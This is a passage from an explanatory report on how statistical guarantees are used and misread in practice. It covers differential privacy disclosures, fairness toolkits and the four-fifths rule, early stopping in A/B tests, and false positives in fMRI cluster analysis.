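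Published values can also be wrong. OhmConnect, an energy company, shared smart meter data under a reported ε of 0.843. The calculation lowered ε to account for using only a random sample of the data, which does improve privacy, but it used the wrong formula. Desfontaines gets 4.72 with the right one, or 6.8 if the company's sampling method doesn't justify the reduction. A reader who relied on the published figure would think an attacker starting at 50-50 could reach at most 70% confidence, when the limit at 4.72 is 99%.

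In other cases the number is right, but readers can easily misread what it covers. Google researchers published a study of people's movements with an ε of 0.66 but didn't state explicitly what the ε applied to. It applied to whether a user had travelled between two particular small areas in a particular week. The researchers clarified this after others pointed out that readers might think it covered everything about a user.

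Desfontaines lists fifteen more deployments separately, most of them because the organisation hasn't fully documented its parameters. Microsoft gives ε = 4 for a tool that suggests replies to messages, but its description doesn't specify the privacy unit. A US government release on graduates' incomes gives no specific parameters. Some organisations also take steps that the guarantee doesn't cover. Facebook, for example, left regions with fewer than 300 users out of its movement maps, and doesn't appear to have used differential privacy to choose them.

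### What people take the descriptions to mean

Few members of the public will look up these details, so the wording of the privacy promise matters. *SoK* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of how usable differential privacy is. In one of them, a 2021 survey, Cummings and colleagues recruited 1,216 US respondents online and gave different groups different material. They concluded that the descriptions organisations use set people's expectations haphazardly and can mislead them about a particular system.

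More explanation doesn't always help. Song and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to share their data, even though few understood the explanations. This is worrying because a company that wants data can benefit from explanations its users don't understand.

Giving people the odds seems to work better. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara et al., 2023) tested three ways of explaining ε on 963 people, two that gave odds and one that showed examples of possible results. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, people could be told that the noisy answer will be "yes" in 73 of 100 cases if their true answer is yes, and in 27 of 100 if it is no. The explanations with odds worked better than both the examples and a standard description that left ε out. People were also less willing to share their data when ε was larger, so they were responding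 to the level of protection. The survey asked about hypothetical decisions, and people who tap through a phone's setup screens probably pay less attention.

### Privacy theater and measured leakage

Critics call it "privacy theater" when an organisation presents weak protection as strong. Smart and colleagues and Sarathy argue, in Song and colleagues' summary, that organisations that don't disclose their parameters may mislead people about how well differential privacy protects them. Apple's first system is a fair example, since outsiders had to reverse-engineer it to learn that the privacy budget was renewed daily.

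Defenders reply that ε describes the worst case and that real leakage is often far smaller. In Google's system for discovering new words typed on Android phones, for example, ε is 10 for someone who sees what each phone sends, but only 0.32 (with a δ_DP of 10⁻¹⁰) for someone who sees the combined results. But the guarantee covers a single word, and a user can contribute 60 words in 60 days, so simple addition raises the 0.32 to about 19 over that period.

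Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

This is good evidence that private training reduces copying, but it doesn't rule it out. Finding no copied text in a million samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in a million. The training data contained enough text for about 13 billion sequences, so if the sample was representative, tens of thousands of passages could still be reproducible. The test also wouldn't detect facts that the model revealed in different words.

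A large ε doesn't prove harm, as its defenders say. But a company that defends an ε of 38 a day on the grounds that real attackers are weaker than the worst case is guessing what those attackers know. Its system may still be safe, but the evidence would have to come from tests and from controls on who can see the data, and the company should say so.

### Publishing every ε

In a 2019 paper subtitled *Expose your Epsilons!*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register of differential privacy deployments. They wanted it to include the privacy parameters, the reasons for each choice and how the organisation had tested its assumptions. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) lists the register's aims as shared learning, oversight and pressure on organisations to provide meaningful protection.

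The 2025 NIST guide uses a pyramid to show what a differential privacy claim needs. At the top are ε and the unit of privacy, so a company that says only that it "uses differential privacy", or gives an ε without a unit, hasn't made a claim that anyone can evaluate. The lower levels cover things that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security and the way the organisation collected the data. Companies don't have to follow the guide. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted similar information on a privacy label, along with the accuracy of the results and the mechanism used.

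OpenDP now hosts a working registry of differential privacy deployments. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) documented 21 deployments from public sources for an earlier prototype. Ten entries had the fullest level of detail, including the privacy accounting and any use of the raw data beforehand. Eight had the main parameters and the privacy unit, and three had only basic information. The researchers chose a mix of deployments, partly based on how much documentation existed, so these proportions don't show how open organisations are in general.

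They also asked 16 practitioners, most of them experts, to judge the entries. Most looked at ε together with its unit, and one pointed out that a guarantee per user per day eventually becomes "vacuous" for someone whose data an attacker can watch over time. Two wanted the whole range of ε and δ_DP pairs rather than a single pair, which would help with cases like the census. But the practitioners expected organisations to hesitate over the effort and the risk of publishing their choices.

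NIST may eventually host the registry. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) published a draft proposal, and a timeline in Howarth's slides put the launch at about August 2026. In March 2026 the group was still revising the proposal after public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

Companies and agencies differ in how much they disclose about their use of differential privacy. Google published the ε for VaultGemma, the unit of data it protects, and how the guarantee treats repeated text, while Apple's post about its AI features gives less detail than its earlier overview. The Census Bureau published the privacy budget for each of its 2020 files, but it may not be able to use differential privacy again. In June, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported on an order that bans the bureau from adding statistical noise to protect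 privacy. Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will prevent the bureau from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

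## How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and similar toolkits mostly supply fairness metrics and corrections, not guarantees. Unlike the Seldonian Toolkit, they don't normally attach a failure probability δ to the finished model, so studies of their users are evidence about the use of guarantees only by analogy. But these studies show how people use packaged statistical methods at work, and a developer who treats a small measured gap between groups as proof of fairness would probably misread a confidence level too.

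Microsoft Research started Fairlearn, which a community of volunteers now maintains, and IBM developed AI Fairness 360. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, counted more than 71 metrics and nine corrections in IBM's toolkit. One of the corrections, reweighing, is a good example of what such methods do. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients from group A, 60 of whom returned within a month, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom returned. Reweighing gives each patient a weight for training the model:

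weight = (share of patients in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both.

A returning patient from group B gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.45)/0.15 = 1.5, and one from group A gets (0.5 × 0.45)/0.30 = 0.75. When the patients who didn't return are weighted the same way, the weighted return rate is 45% in both groups. This removes the link between group and outcome from the training data, but it doesn't prove that the model will treat new patients from both groups equally, so the developer still has to measure that.

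### Dropping the sensitive column

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received data on about 650 Portuguese secondary school students and built a model to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored two toolkits, picked one, and tried to use it to assess and correct their model while thinking aloud.

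Nine of the 11 participants assumed sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to remove bias by dropping or ignoring features such as sex or address. One of them said, "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training." (The paper's lists of participants don't quite match, so the count of seven may be off by one.)

This often fails because other features act as proxies, carrying much of the same information. Suppose a model offers tutoring to 40% of students in one town and 70% of students elsewhere. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in that town, the model offers tutoring to 46% of group B and 64% of group A, although group membership is not one of its inputs. Similarly, in the simulation of job applicants described earlier, the regression favoured one group without using group membership as an input. None of the seven considered whether a neutral-looking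 feature might be a proxy.

Developers have some reason to drop the sex column, since treating people differently because of their sex can itself be unlawful. They can leave it out of the model and still keep it for testing. Deleting it altogether removes the data on group membership that every group metric requires.

The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants started with regression, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which predicts a category, after seeing that both toolkits supported it better. One picked a decision tree because Fairlearn's example used one. Only two participants objected to changing a problem to suit a tool.

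The change may have been reasonable here, since a school either offers a student tutoring or doesn't. But a category doesn't show how far behind each student is. If the model labels 20% of boys and 20% of girls as likely to fail, a toolkit will report equal rates, even if those girls are much further below the pass mark than the boys and need more help.

Most participants copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the choice of metrics or sensitive features. They had only about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits, which would encourage copying, but when asked, they said they expected to do the same at work.

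Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey, in which 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, even assuming a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers advertised the survey partly in online communities about fairness, and 50 of the 71 people who started it didn't finish. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, and this lack of process may explain the preference for fast solutions better than carelessness does.

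### Reflection or a checkbox

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied whether a toolkit changes how people work. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had experience with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten did one modelling task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then did another task.

The tasks were to predict hospital readmissions and the use of medical services, and the researchers had planted problems in the data. In one dataset, a patient's region was a close proxy for race. In the other, most of the missing body weights belonged to women, so deleting incomplete records, a common cleaning step, would have removed mostly women. Participants could also raise the more basic question of whether an insurer should set prices from such predictions at all.

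The toolkits made practitioners more aware of fairness methods and more likely to use them. They didn't make people think more about harms the metrics don't cover, such as a harmful purpose for the model, and some users stopped questioning the metrics' limits. The effect also depended on users' training and what their employers rewarded, so one team could use the software carefully while another treated it as a formality.

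In the interview material that Balayn and colleagues published alongside their paper, nine participants would have consulted experts or the law when choosing a fairness metric. Some weighed the harm from a missed case against the harm from a false alarm. Eleven would have run every available metric, and one of them explained that fairness matters in a hospital.

Running every metric can produce contradictory results. In the readmission example, a perfect model would flag 60 patients in group A and 30 in group B. It makes no errors, so it passes any comparison of error rates, but it flags group B half as often, so it fails any test that requires equal selection rates. A model that flagged 45 in each group would pass that test, but it would miss at least 15 returning patients in group A and wrongly flag at least 15 in group B. Choosing between these models requires knowing what the hospital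 will do with the prediction, which a list of metrics doesn't include.

Five participants, including one who had planned to run every fairness metric, warned that people might use the metrics as a checkbox. One said it is easy to think "we checked the fairness box" after adding a particular library.

The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about toolkits themselves, because only ten people took part and the tutorial taught algorithmic fairness as well as the software. A lecture without a toolkit might have had the same effect. The worry about checkboxes is more credible. The participants were unpaid volunteers who typically wanted to learn about algorithmic harms, so they were probably more reflective than the average developer.

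*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports similar problems with interpretability tools, which display how a model's inputs affect its predictions. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using such tools and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One of Deng and colleagues' participants felt uncomfortable because Fairlearn "was doing something to the data" that they couldn't see, but relaxed once they saw its dashboard. Nothing suggests that this dashboard was wrong, but if people can't describe a chart accurately, feeling reassured by it doesn't show that they have checked the model.

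According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of people using a fairness dashboard, no validated questionnaire exists for testing how people understand fairness metrics.

### When a ratio becomes a verdict

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applicants, and the model selects 20 of 50 men (40%) and 16 of 50 women (32%). A common fairness metric divides the lower rate by the higher one, giving 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. Many developers have heard that 80% is the legal limit in the United States, so a dashboard might show this result in green.

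The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/16 − 1/50 + 1/20 − 1/50) ≈ 0.27,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 1.36. The data are consistent with a model that selects women less than half as often as men, and also with one that favours women. If the company had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.85, and with one fewer it would have been 0.75.

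A cut-off of 0.80 therefore often gives the wrong result on samples this small. If the model's true selection rate is 40% for both groups, the women's rate will still fall below four-fifths of the men's in about 18% of samples, and the men's rate will fall below four-fifths of the women's equally often. If the true rates are 40% for men and 24% for women, the model will still pass in about 17% of samples.

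Definitions differ on whether a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes the rule as a test of whether the ratio is less than 80%, so 0.80 passes. The definition that computer scientists adopted in 2015 counts a ratio of 0.8 or below as disparate impact, so 0.80 fails. Because of rounding, Python calculates 0.32/0.40 as 0.7999999999999999, so a program that checks for "less than 0.8" would also fail this company.

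The legal problem is more serious than the arithmetic. In US law, disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to Californian guidance from 1972. According to one participant's account, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help decide which employers to look at first, when the main agency faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The agencies explained that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

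A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win a disparate impact case in court, and Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The plaintiff has to choose a relevant comparison population, apply a suitable statistical test and show what caused the disparity. In a case about firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, the court may have to decide whether to compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for the business.

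A large employer could therefore pass the four-fifths rule and still lose a discrimination case. If it selects 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,700 of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, which passes. But if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion. Watkins and Chen cite a recent case in which a federal court decided that satisfying the rule wasn't a sufficient defence.

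Toolkits encourage the mistake by naming the ratio after the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, argues that few if any toolkit users will know the difference. AI Fairness 360 has a correction called DisparateImpactRemover, which sounds as though it removes a legal liability, but it only changes data. The rule also applies to employment, and US fair lending regulations don't mention it, so a bank that uses 0.80 as its pass mark is using an employment threshold for lending. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes a large gap between academic work on fairness and the tools that regulators and plaintiffs need.

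The law can also change while the code stays the same. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department then repealed its regulations on the subject, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). A "disparate impact" score is now even less reliable for predicting what the federal government will pursue.

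The ratio is still useful for its original purpose of picking out cases that deserve a closer look. A toolkit could support that use by labeling the ratio a "selection-rate ratio" and printing its confidence interval next to it.

### What public code shows

Interviews can't show how many people use fairness toolkits in real projects. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) searched public GitHub code for 13 fairness libraries and found 204 repositories that used at least one. Of these, 144 (about 71%) were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials, and the other 60 dealt with applications such as credit approval, patient care and policing.

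The 71% is probably too high as an estimate of how people use the libraries, because Das and colleagues removed real-world projects with only one contributor but apparently kept single-contributor tutorials, and because companies keep most of their code private. But some of the 60 real-world projects may be coursework. One of the paper's main examples, an analysis of the use of force by London's police, comes from a repository whose name looks like a university course code.

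In 50 of the 60 projects, developers used general measures such as the number of false positives, and in the other ten they used metrics designed to compare groups. The 50 projects may still have checked fairness, since developers can use general measures to do so, for example by counting false positives separately for men and women. Some uses of these libraries have nothing to do with fairness. One of the 204 repositories, for example, called a fairness library only to convert a file of comments into another format.

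None of the 60 projects used the libraries' metrics for subgroups or individuals. Suppose a model selects 70% of white women and Black men but only 30% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. It selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so separate checks by sex and by race would show equal selection rates.

The policing repository also contains what looks like a mistake, though Das and colleagues print the code without comment. The code subtracts 0.5 from the disparate impact ratio and takes the absolute value. Equal selection rates give a ratio of 1, so if the developer meant to measure the distance from equality, the code should have subtracted 1. As written, a model that selects one group half as often as the other gets a perfect score of zero, and a model that selects both at the same rate gets 0.5. The library computed the ratio correctly but could not check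 how the developer's code used it.

Das and colleagues also collected 4,212 issue discussions (989 issues and 3,223 comments) from the libraries' pages. They used software to group the discussions by the words in them, then labelled the groups by hand. Questions about datasets made up 33% and requests for opinions made up 20%. The category for understanding what fairness means seems to account for only about 2%.

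The paper nevertheless concludes that developers struggle to understand fairness in context. That may well be true, but only some of the requests for opinions were about which metric to use. Others were about ordinary software decisions, such as whether to rely on an outside package. Issue counts are also weak evidence here, as they are for differential privacy libraries, because a developer who drops the column for sex gets no error message and has nothing to report.

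### Who adopts the tools, and which ones last

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners about why they adopt fairness toolkits. People who expected a toolkit to help them at work were more likely to intend to use it. Habit was the best predictor of actual use, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54 compared with 0.16 for intention. This means that an increase of one standard deviation in habit was associated with an increase of 0.54 standard deviations in use.

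That result is less informative than it looks, because using a toolkit out of habit almost by definition means using it often. Voria and colleagues also found no significant link between ease of use and the intention to adopt a toolkit, although Deng and colleagues' participants cared a great deal about getting started quickly. The sample may explain the difference. Voria and colleagues gave priority to people who already knew about fairness toolkits, so anyone who had given up on them early was less likely to take part. The survey measured everything at about the same time and relied on self-reports, so it can't show that expecting good results causes adoption.

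Many fairness toolkits become inactive before practitioners can form a habit of using them. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 open-source fairness tools and classified 32% as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived. It reports that 53% of projects become inactive within three years. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 were still active, and projects backed by companies or other non-academic organisations were generally the most stable.

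An abandoned tool may still calculate its metrics correctly, but nobody will fix its bugs, and it may stop working with newer versions of other software. *Bita* (2025), which describes a chatbot for fairness testing, lists broken dependencies, thin documentation and the assumption that users are experts in machine learning among the common problems with existing tools. A developer under time pressure may copy the metric into their own code instead, where it won't receive later corrections.

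### Do toolkits make decisions fairer?

There is little evidence that fairness toolkits make models fairer. Voria and colleagues write that toolkits "have proven effective in mitigating bias", but they cite only two studies for this, one by Deng and colleagues and an earlier one by Lee and Singh. Both studies asked practitioners about the toolkits and didn't test whether the practitioners' models became fairer.

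The corrections inside the toolkits have been tested more directly, with mixed results. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hort and colleagues, which found that such corrections were ineffective in a significant number of cases and often made models less accurate. In tests like these, researchers apply the methods properly, so the results don't show what happens when a developer has dropped the sensitive column or changed the problem to match an example.

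*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that 68 offered software tools, but that most of the work was purely academic and far from ready for industry.

To show that toolkits help, researchers would have to give one to some teams and not to others, then compare what happened to the people affected by the teams' systems. None of the studies here did this. Balayn and colleagues measured practices, which are closer to outcomes than opinions are, but a team can use more fairness methods without treating anyone more fairly. One of their participants recalled a child benefits scandal and said that officials had adjusted a model's predictions by hand according to their own beliefs. A toolkit that checked only the model's output would have missed those adjustments.

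## False confidence levels from A/B testing tools and brain-imaging software

Companies use A/B testing tools to compare versions of a web page, and neuroscientists use brain-imaging software to find out which parts of the brain respond to a task. Both kinds of software let people who aren't statisticians work at a nominal (stated) failure probability of 5%, but researchers have measured the real rate for both and found that it can be several times higher.

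### Stopping when the result looks significant

An A/B testing tool shows each visitor one of two versions at random and counts how many people click or buy. It then calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the versions are equally good. Many dashboards show 1 minus the p-value and label it "confidence". If a team fixes the number of visitors in advance, waits for them all before checking the result, and accepts only p-values below 5%, it will report a difference in about 5% of the tests where none exists.

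But the dashboard updates all the time, and it is tempting to stop as soon as the result is significant. Suppose a team looks once at the halfway point and once at the end. When the versions are equally good, each look has a 5% chance of a false positive. About two thirds of the false positives at halfway would have faded by the end, but the team has already stopped and declared a winner. The two looks together give a false positive rate of 8.3%. More looks make it worse:

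| Equally spaced looks | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

In *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010), software developer Evan Miller calculated that someone who peeks at a test's results ten times while it is running needs a reported significance of 1.0% to get an actual significance of 5%.

With no limit on the number of visitors, the false positive rate reaches 100%, because random variation eventually carries the result past any fixed threshold. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) also simulated a more careful user, who stops only if the p-value is below 5% and a sample-size calculator confirms that there are enough data to detect the difference measured so far. This amounts to waiting for a p-value of about 0.5%. Even with this stricter rule, the user's false positive rate was more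 than double the nominal 5% after 10,000 observations.

### How an always-valid p-value works

Johari and two colleagues designed a p-value that stays valid whenever the user stops the test, rather than trying to stop people from peeking at results. They argued that users want to find real improvements quickly and that "the user is right". The commercial platform Optimizely launched the method in January 2015. Johari advised the company, and the other two worked there.

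After each visitor, the program calculates how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. This number, Λ, is a likelihood ratio averaged over a range of possible differences, and it starts at 1. If the versions are equally good, Λ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It can rise or fall, but its expected value after the next visitor equals its current value.

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 can't have more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were 10%, a gambler who always left at $20 would walk away with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, when there is no real difference,

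Pr(Λ ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far. It falls below 5% only if Λ has passed 20, so the limit on false positives holds no matter when the test stops.

For large samples, the platform's approximation to Λ is

Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) · exp(d²τ² / (2V(V + τ²))),

where d is the measured difference, V is the estimated variance of d, and τ is the typical size of the differences that the designers expect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 visitors sign up on the old page and 1,100 of 10,000 on the new one, and τ is one percentage point. The ordinary p-value is 2.1%, which a dashboard would show as 98% confidence. But Λ is only 3.7, so if it has never been higher, the always-valid p-value is 27%.

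Waiting for stronger evidence takes more visitors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 11%, an ordinary test needs about 14,750 visitors per version, while the always-valid test may need up to 28,600. But the always-valid test can stop early if the effect is large. If the true rise is from 10% to 12%, it has at least a 50% chance of finishing by about 5,000 visitors per version, while an ordinary test planned for the smaller rise still has to run to all 14,750.

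Johari and colleagues compared the two methods on data from more than 40,000 past experiments. When the ordinary test was planned for the true effect size, the always-valid test was sometimes shorter but sometimes needed two or three times as many visitors. When the planned effect size was off by 30% or 50%, the always-valid test was typically much shorter. Errors this large are common, so in practice the always-valid test requires fewer extra visitors than the first comparison suggests.

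An always-valid method solves only the problem of when to stop a test. A dashboard that tests eight measures still has more chances of a false positive than one that tests a single measure, so Optimizely added a separate correction for multiple tests. Adobe later adopted an always-valid method too, as Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

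### Did experimenters really stop early?

The inflated rates above apply only to people who stop because of the p-value. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) looked for such people in 2,101 experiments that 916 Optimizely accounts started in April 2014, before the new method. Using each experiment's daily results, they compared days when the displayed confidence was just below a round number with days when it had just reached one. An experiment at 89.4% hardly differs from one at 89.6%, but the dashboard showed 89% for the first and 90% for the second. If experimenters were much more likely to stop when they saw 90%, the displayed number was probably the reason.

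Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of experimenters whose tests neared 90% confidence stopped them for that reason. Among those who did, early stopping raised the share of significant results that were false from 33% to 42%.

The 57% estimate is fragile. Berman and colleagues fitted 29 models of the jump at 90%, using different ranges around the threshold and either straight or curved lines. Only four showed a jump that was significant at the 5% level. They based the 57% on the range and curve with the smallest p-value. A straight line over the same range shows no jump, although the curve fits the data better. Another version of the paper, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (December 2018), puts the share at 73%.

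Miller and Hosanagar (2025) found "essentially no evidence" of early stopping in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a different platform (*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*). If people had stopped experiments as soon as the p-value dropped below 5%, many final p-values should have been just under 5%, but they weren't. An earlier version, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), describes a dashboard that seemed likely to encourage early stopping, since it moved a result from "pending" to "actionable" and changed its colour at 95% confidence.

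That earlier version also estimates how much early stopping the method could have missed. If experimenters had checked once a day and intended to stop 30% of tests early, the method would have detected it at least 95% of the time. If they had intended to stop only 10% early, the method would have detected it about 20% of the time. Early stopping would be even harder to detect with weekly checks, because the p-value can fall far below 5% between them. Yet five weekly checks are enough to raise the error rate to 14%.

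Both studies' findings may be correct for the users they covered. Optimizely had a free tier for at least part of the period, and Berman and colleagues measured whether visitors clicked anywhere on the page. All the firms in the other study paid for the service, and their main measure was usually whether visitors bought something, so a mistake would cost them more. Early stopping can be common, but there isn't enough evidence here to conclude that it usually is.

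False winners come mainly from testing changes that have no effect, rather than from early stopping. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that about 70% of tested changes have no effect and that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level are false. A valid 5% error rate therefore doesn't mean that 5% of winners are false, just as δ doesn't give the share of returned Seldonian models that are unsafe. Optimizely's old dashboard made this harder to understand by labelling its confidence figure "Chance to beat the baseline".

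### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Brain-imaging software could report the wrong error rate even when people used it correctly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Testing each voxel with a 5% chance of a false finding would produce false findings in almost every study, so the software is designed to limit the chance of any false finding across the whole brain to 5%.

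A popular method is to test clusters of voxels. The software selects all voxels with a p-value below a starting threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001, and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. It then reports clusters that are larger than expected by chance. To calculate that size cutoff, it needs a model of how random noise is correlated between nearby voxels.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on public scans of 499 healthy people who had no task to do in the scanner. They analysed random groups of these scans as if the people had been doing a task at set times, or split them into two groups and looked for a difference. Any significant finding was therefore false. According to RealKM's *Validity of countless functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies in doubt*, the researchers ran 1,000 random analyses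 for each of 192 combinations of settings, with each of five tools from the three packages and each of three ways of setting the threshold, or 2.88 million in all. About 50 of every 1,000 should have produced a false finding.

Testing voxel by voxel was safe, with error rates below 5%. According to *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (Reimers, 2016), testing clusters with a starting threshold of 0.01 gave false findings in 50% or more of analyses, with reported rates of up to 70%. A threshold of 0.001 was much better, but the error rate was still almost always above 5%.

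The researchers also tried a permutation test, which makes few assumptions about the noise. It compares two groups by shuffling people between them thousands of times and recording the largest cluster each time, which gives an estimate from the data of how large clusters get by chance. The test had the correct 5% false-positive rate for comparisons between two groups. It sometimes failed for single groups, where there is no second group to shuffle people into and the test relies on the errors being symmetric.

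### A wrong assumption and an old bug

The packages modeled the similarity between voxels as falling off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so random noise forms larger clusters than the model predicts, and the software reports these clusters as brain activity. The packages also modeled the noise as equally smooth throughout the brain, which it is not.

AFNI also had a bug, which went unnoticed for about 15 years until its developers fixed it in 2015. One of its programs calculated the minimum cluster size using too small an image, which has less room for large random clusters, so the minimum was too low. But the wrong assumption caused most of the errors, and the cluster tests in SPM and FSL failed too, even though neither had this bug. Headlines quoted in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) nonetheless attributed 15 years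 of doubtful research to a software bug.

A stricter significance level would not have helped much. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund and colleagues ran 18,000 more analyses with FSL and a starting threshold of 0.001. Lowering the nominal error rate from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false findings but removed only about 31%. If the real rate at a nominal 5% were 20%, a researcher who asked for 99% confidence would still get false findings about 14% of the time.

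*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply by Flandin and Friston, defended the method behind SPM. They wrote that the cluster test fails "when, and only when" the starting threshold is too lenient, and that this was well known, because the theory relies on approximations that hold only for strict thresholds. They have a point about the worst results, but the error rates above 5% at the stricter threshold contradict "only when".

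Many users evidently didn't know about the problem or didn't act on it. FSL's default threshold was 0.01. Nichols reproduced data on 480 papers on a blog, and 78% of the FSL studies in those data used a threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one, compared with 9% of the SPM studies. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 papers from 2017 and found that FSL users had barely changed their thresholds. Researchers had probably analysed some of those data before the warning, but the default clearly matters more than advice in the specialist literature.

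Other critics objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analyses with two alternating tasks and with different timings for each person, and the error rates didn't fall. They also found that data from one of the three sites contained signals from sources such as breathing and heartbeat, which could look like a shared response in people who were doing nothing. After they cleaned the data and used a two-sided test, the permutation test gave correct error rates for single groups too.

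Error rates also depend on a setting that few people would suspect, the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, and noted that the original study had tried only the default.

AFNI's developers replaced the bell curve with one that falls off more slowly and added a permutation test. The new curve still assumed that smoothness was the same everywhere, and in 2018 tests AFNI's error rates were still too high on some data.

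### From 40,000 papers to about 3,500

*Cluster failure* originally said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", an estimate of the whole literature. Nichols regretted the number and calculated a better one in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, and 79% of those used clusters, which leaves about 15,000. Of these, 24%, or roughly 3,500 papers, used a starting threshold of 0.01 or more lenient. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues put the figure at no less than 10% of 23,000 studies.

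The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying it changed the interpretation and not the facts, but later agreed. The corrected paper refers to "a number of fMRI studies". Nichols added that even the 3,500 papers aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a more accurate test. Another 13,000 or so papers hadn't corrected for multiple tests at all, and the news stories mostly left them out.

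### What carries over to safety guarantees

The calculations in A/B testing tools were correct for teams that waited until the planned end of a test to read the results, but users checked earlier. Always-valid p-values fixed this by letting users check results while a test was running. In brain imaging, a careful user could follow the instructions and still get a 50% error rate, so changing users' habits would not have been enough. Finding the problem required testing the software on real data with a known answer, because simulated noise would have missed it if the noise followed the same bell curve that the software assumed.

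Always-valid bounds could help with some safety tests by letting a developer keep adding data about one fixed model and check the result as often as they liked. Rerunning the test with a new model after each refusal would still weaken the guarantee.

Library developers could also copy the brain-imaging experiment. They could treat a very large real dataset as the whole population, calculate a model's error rate in it, then draw thousands of small samples and count how often the library's bound passes a model whose error rate is over the limit. With enough rare cases in the dataset, this would expose failures like the t-test's 61% error rate on the tumour classifier. It wouldn't show what happens when the model is used on a different population.

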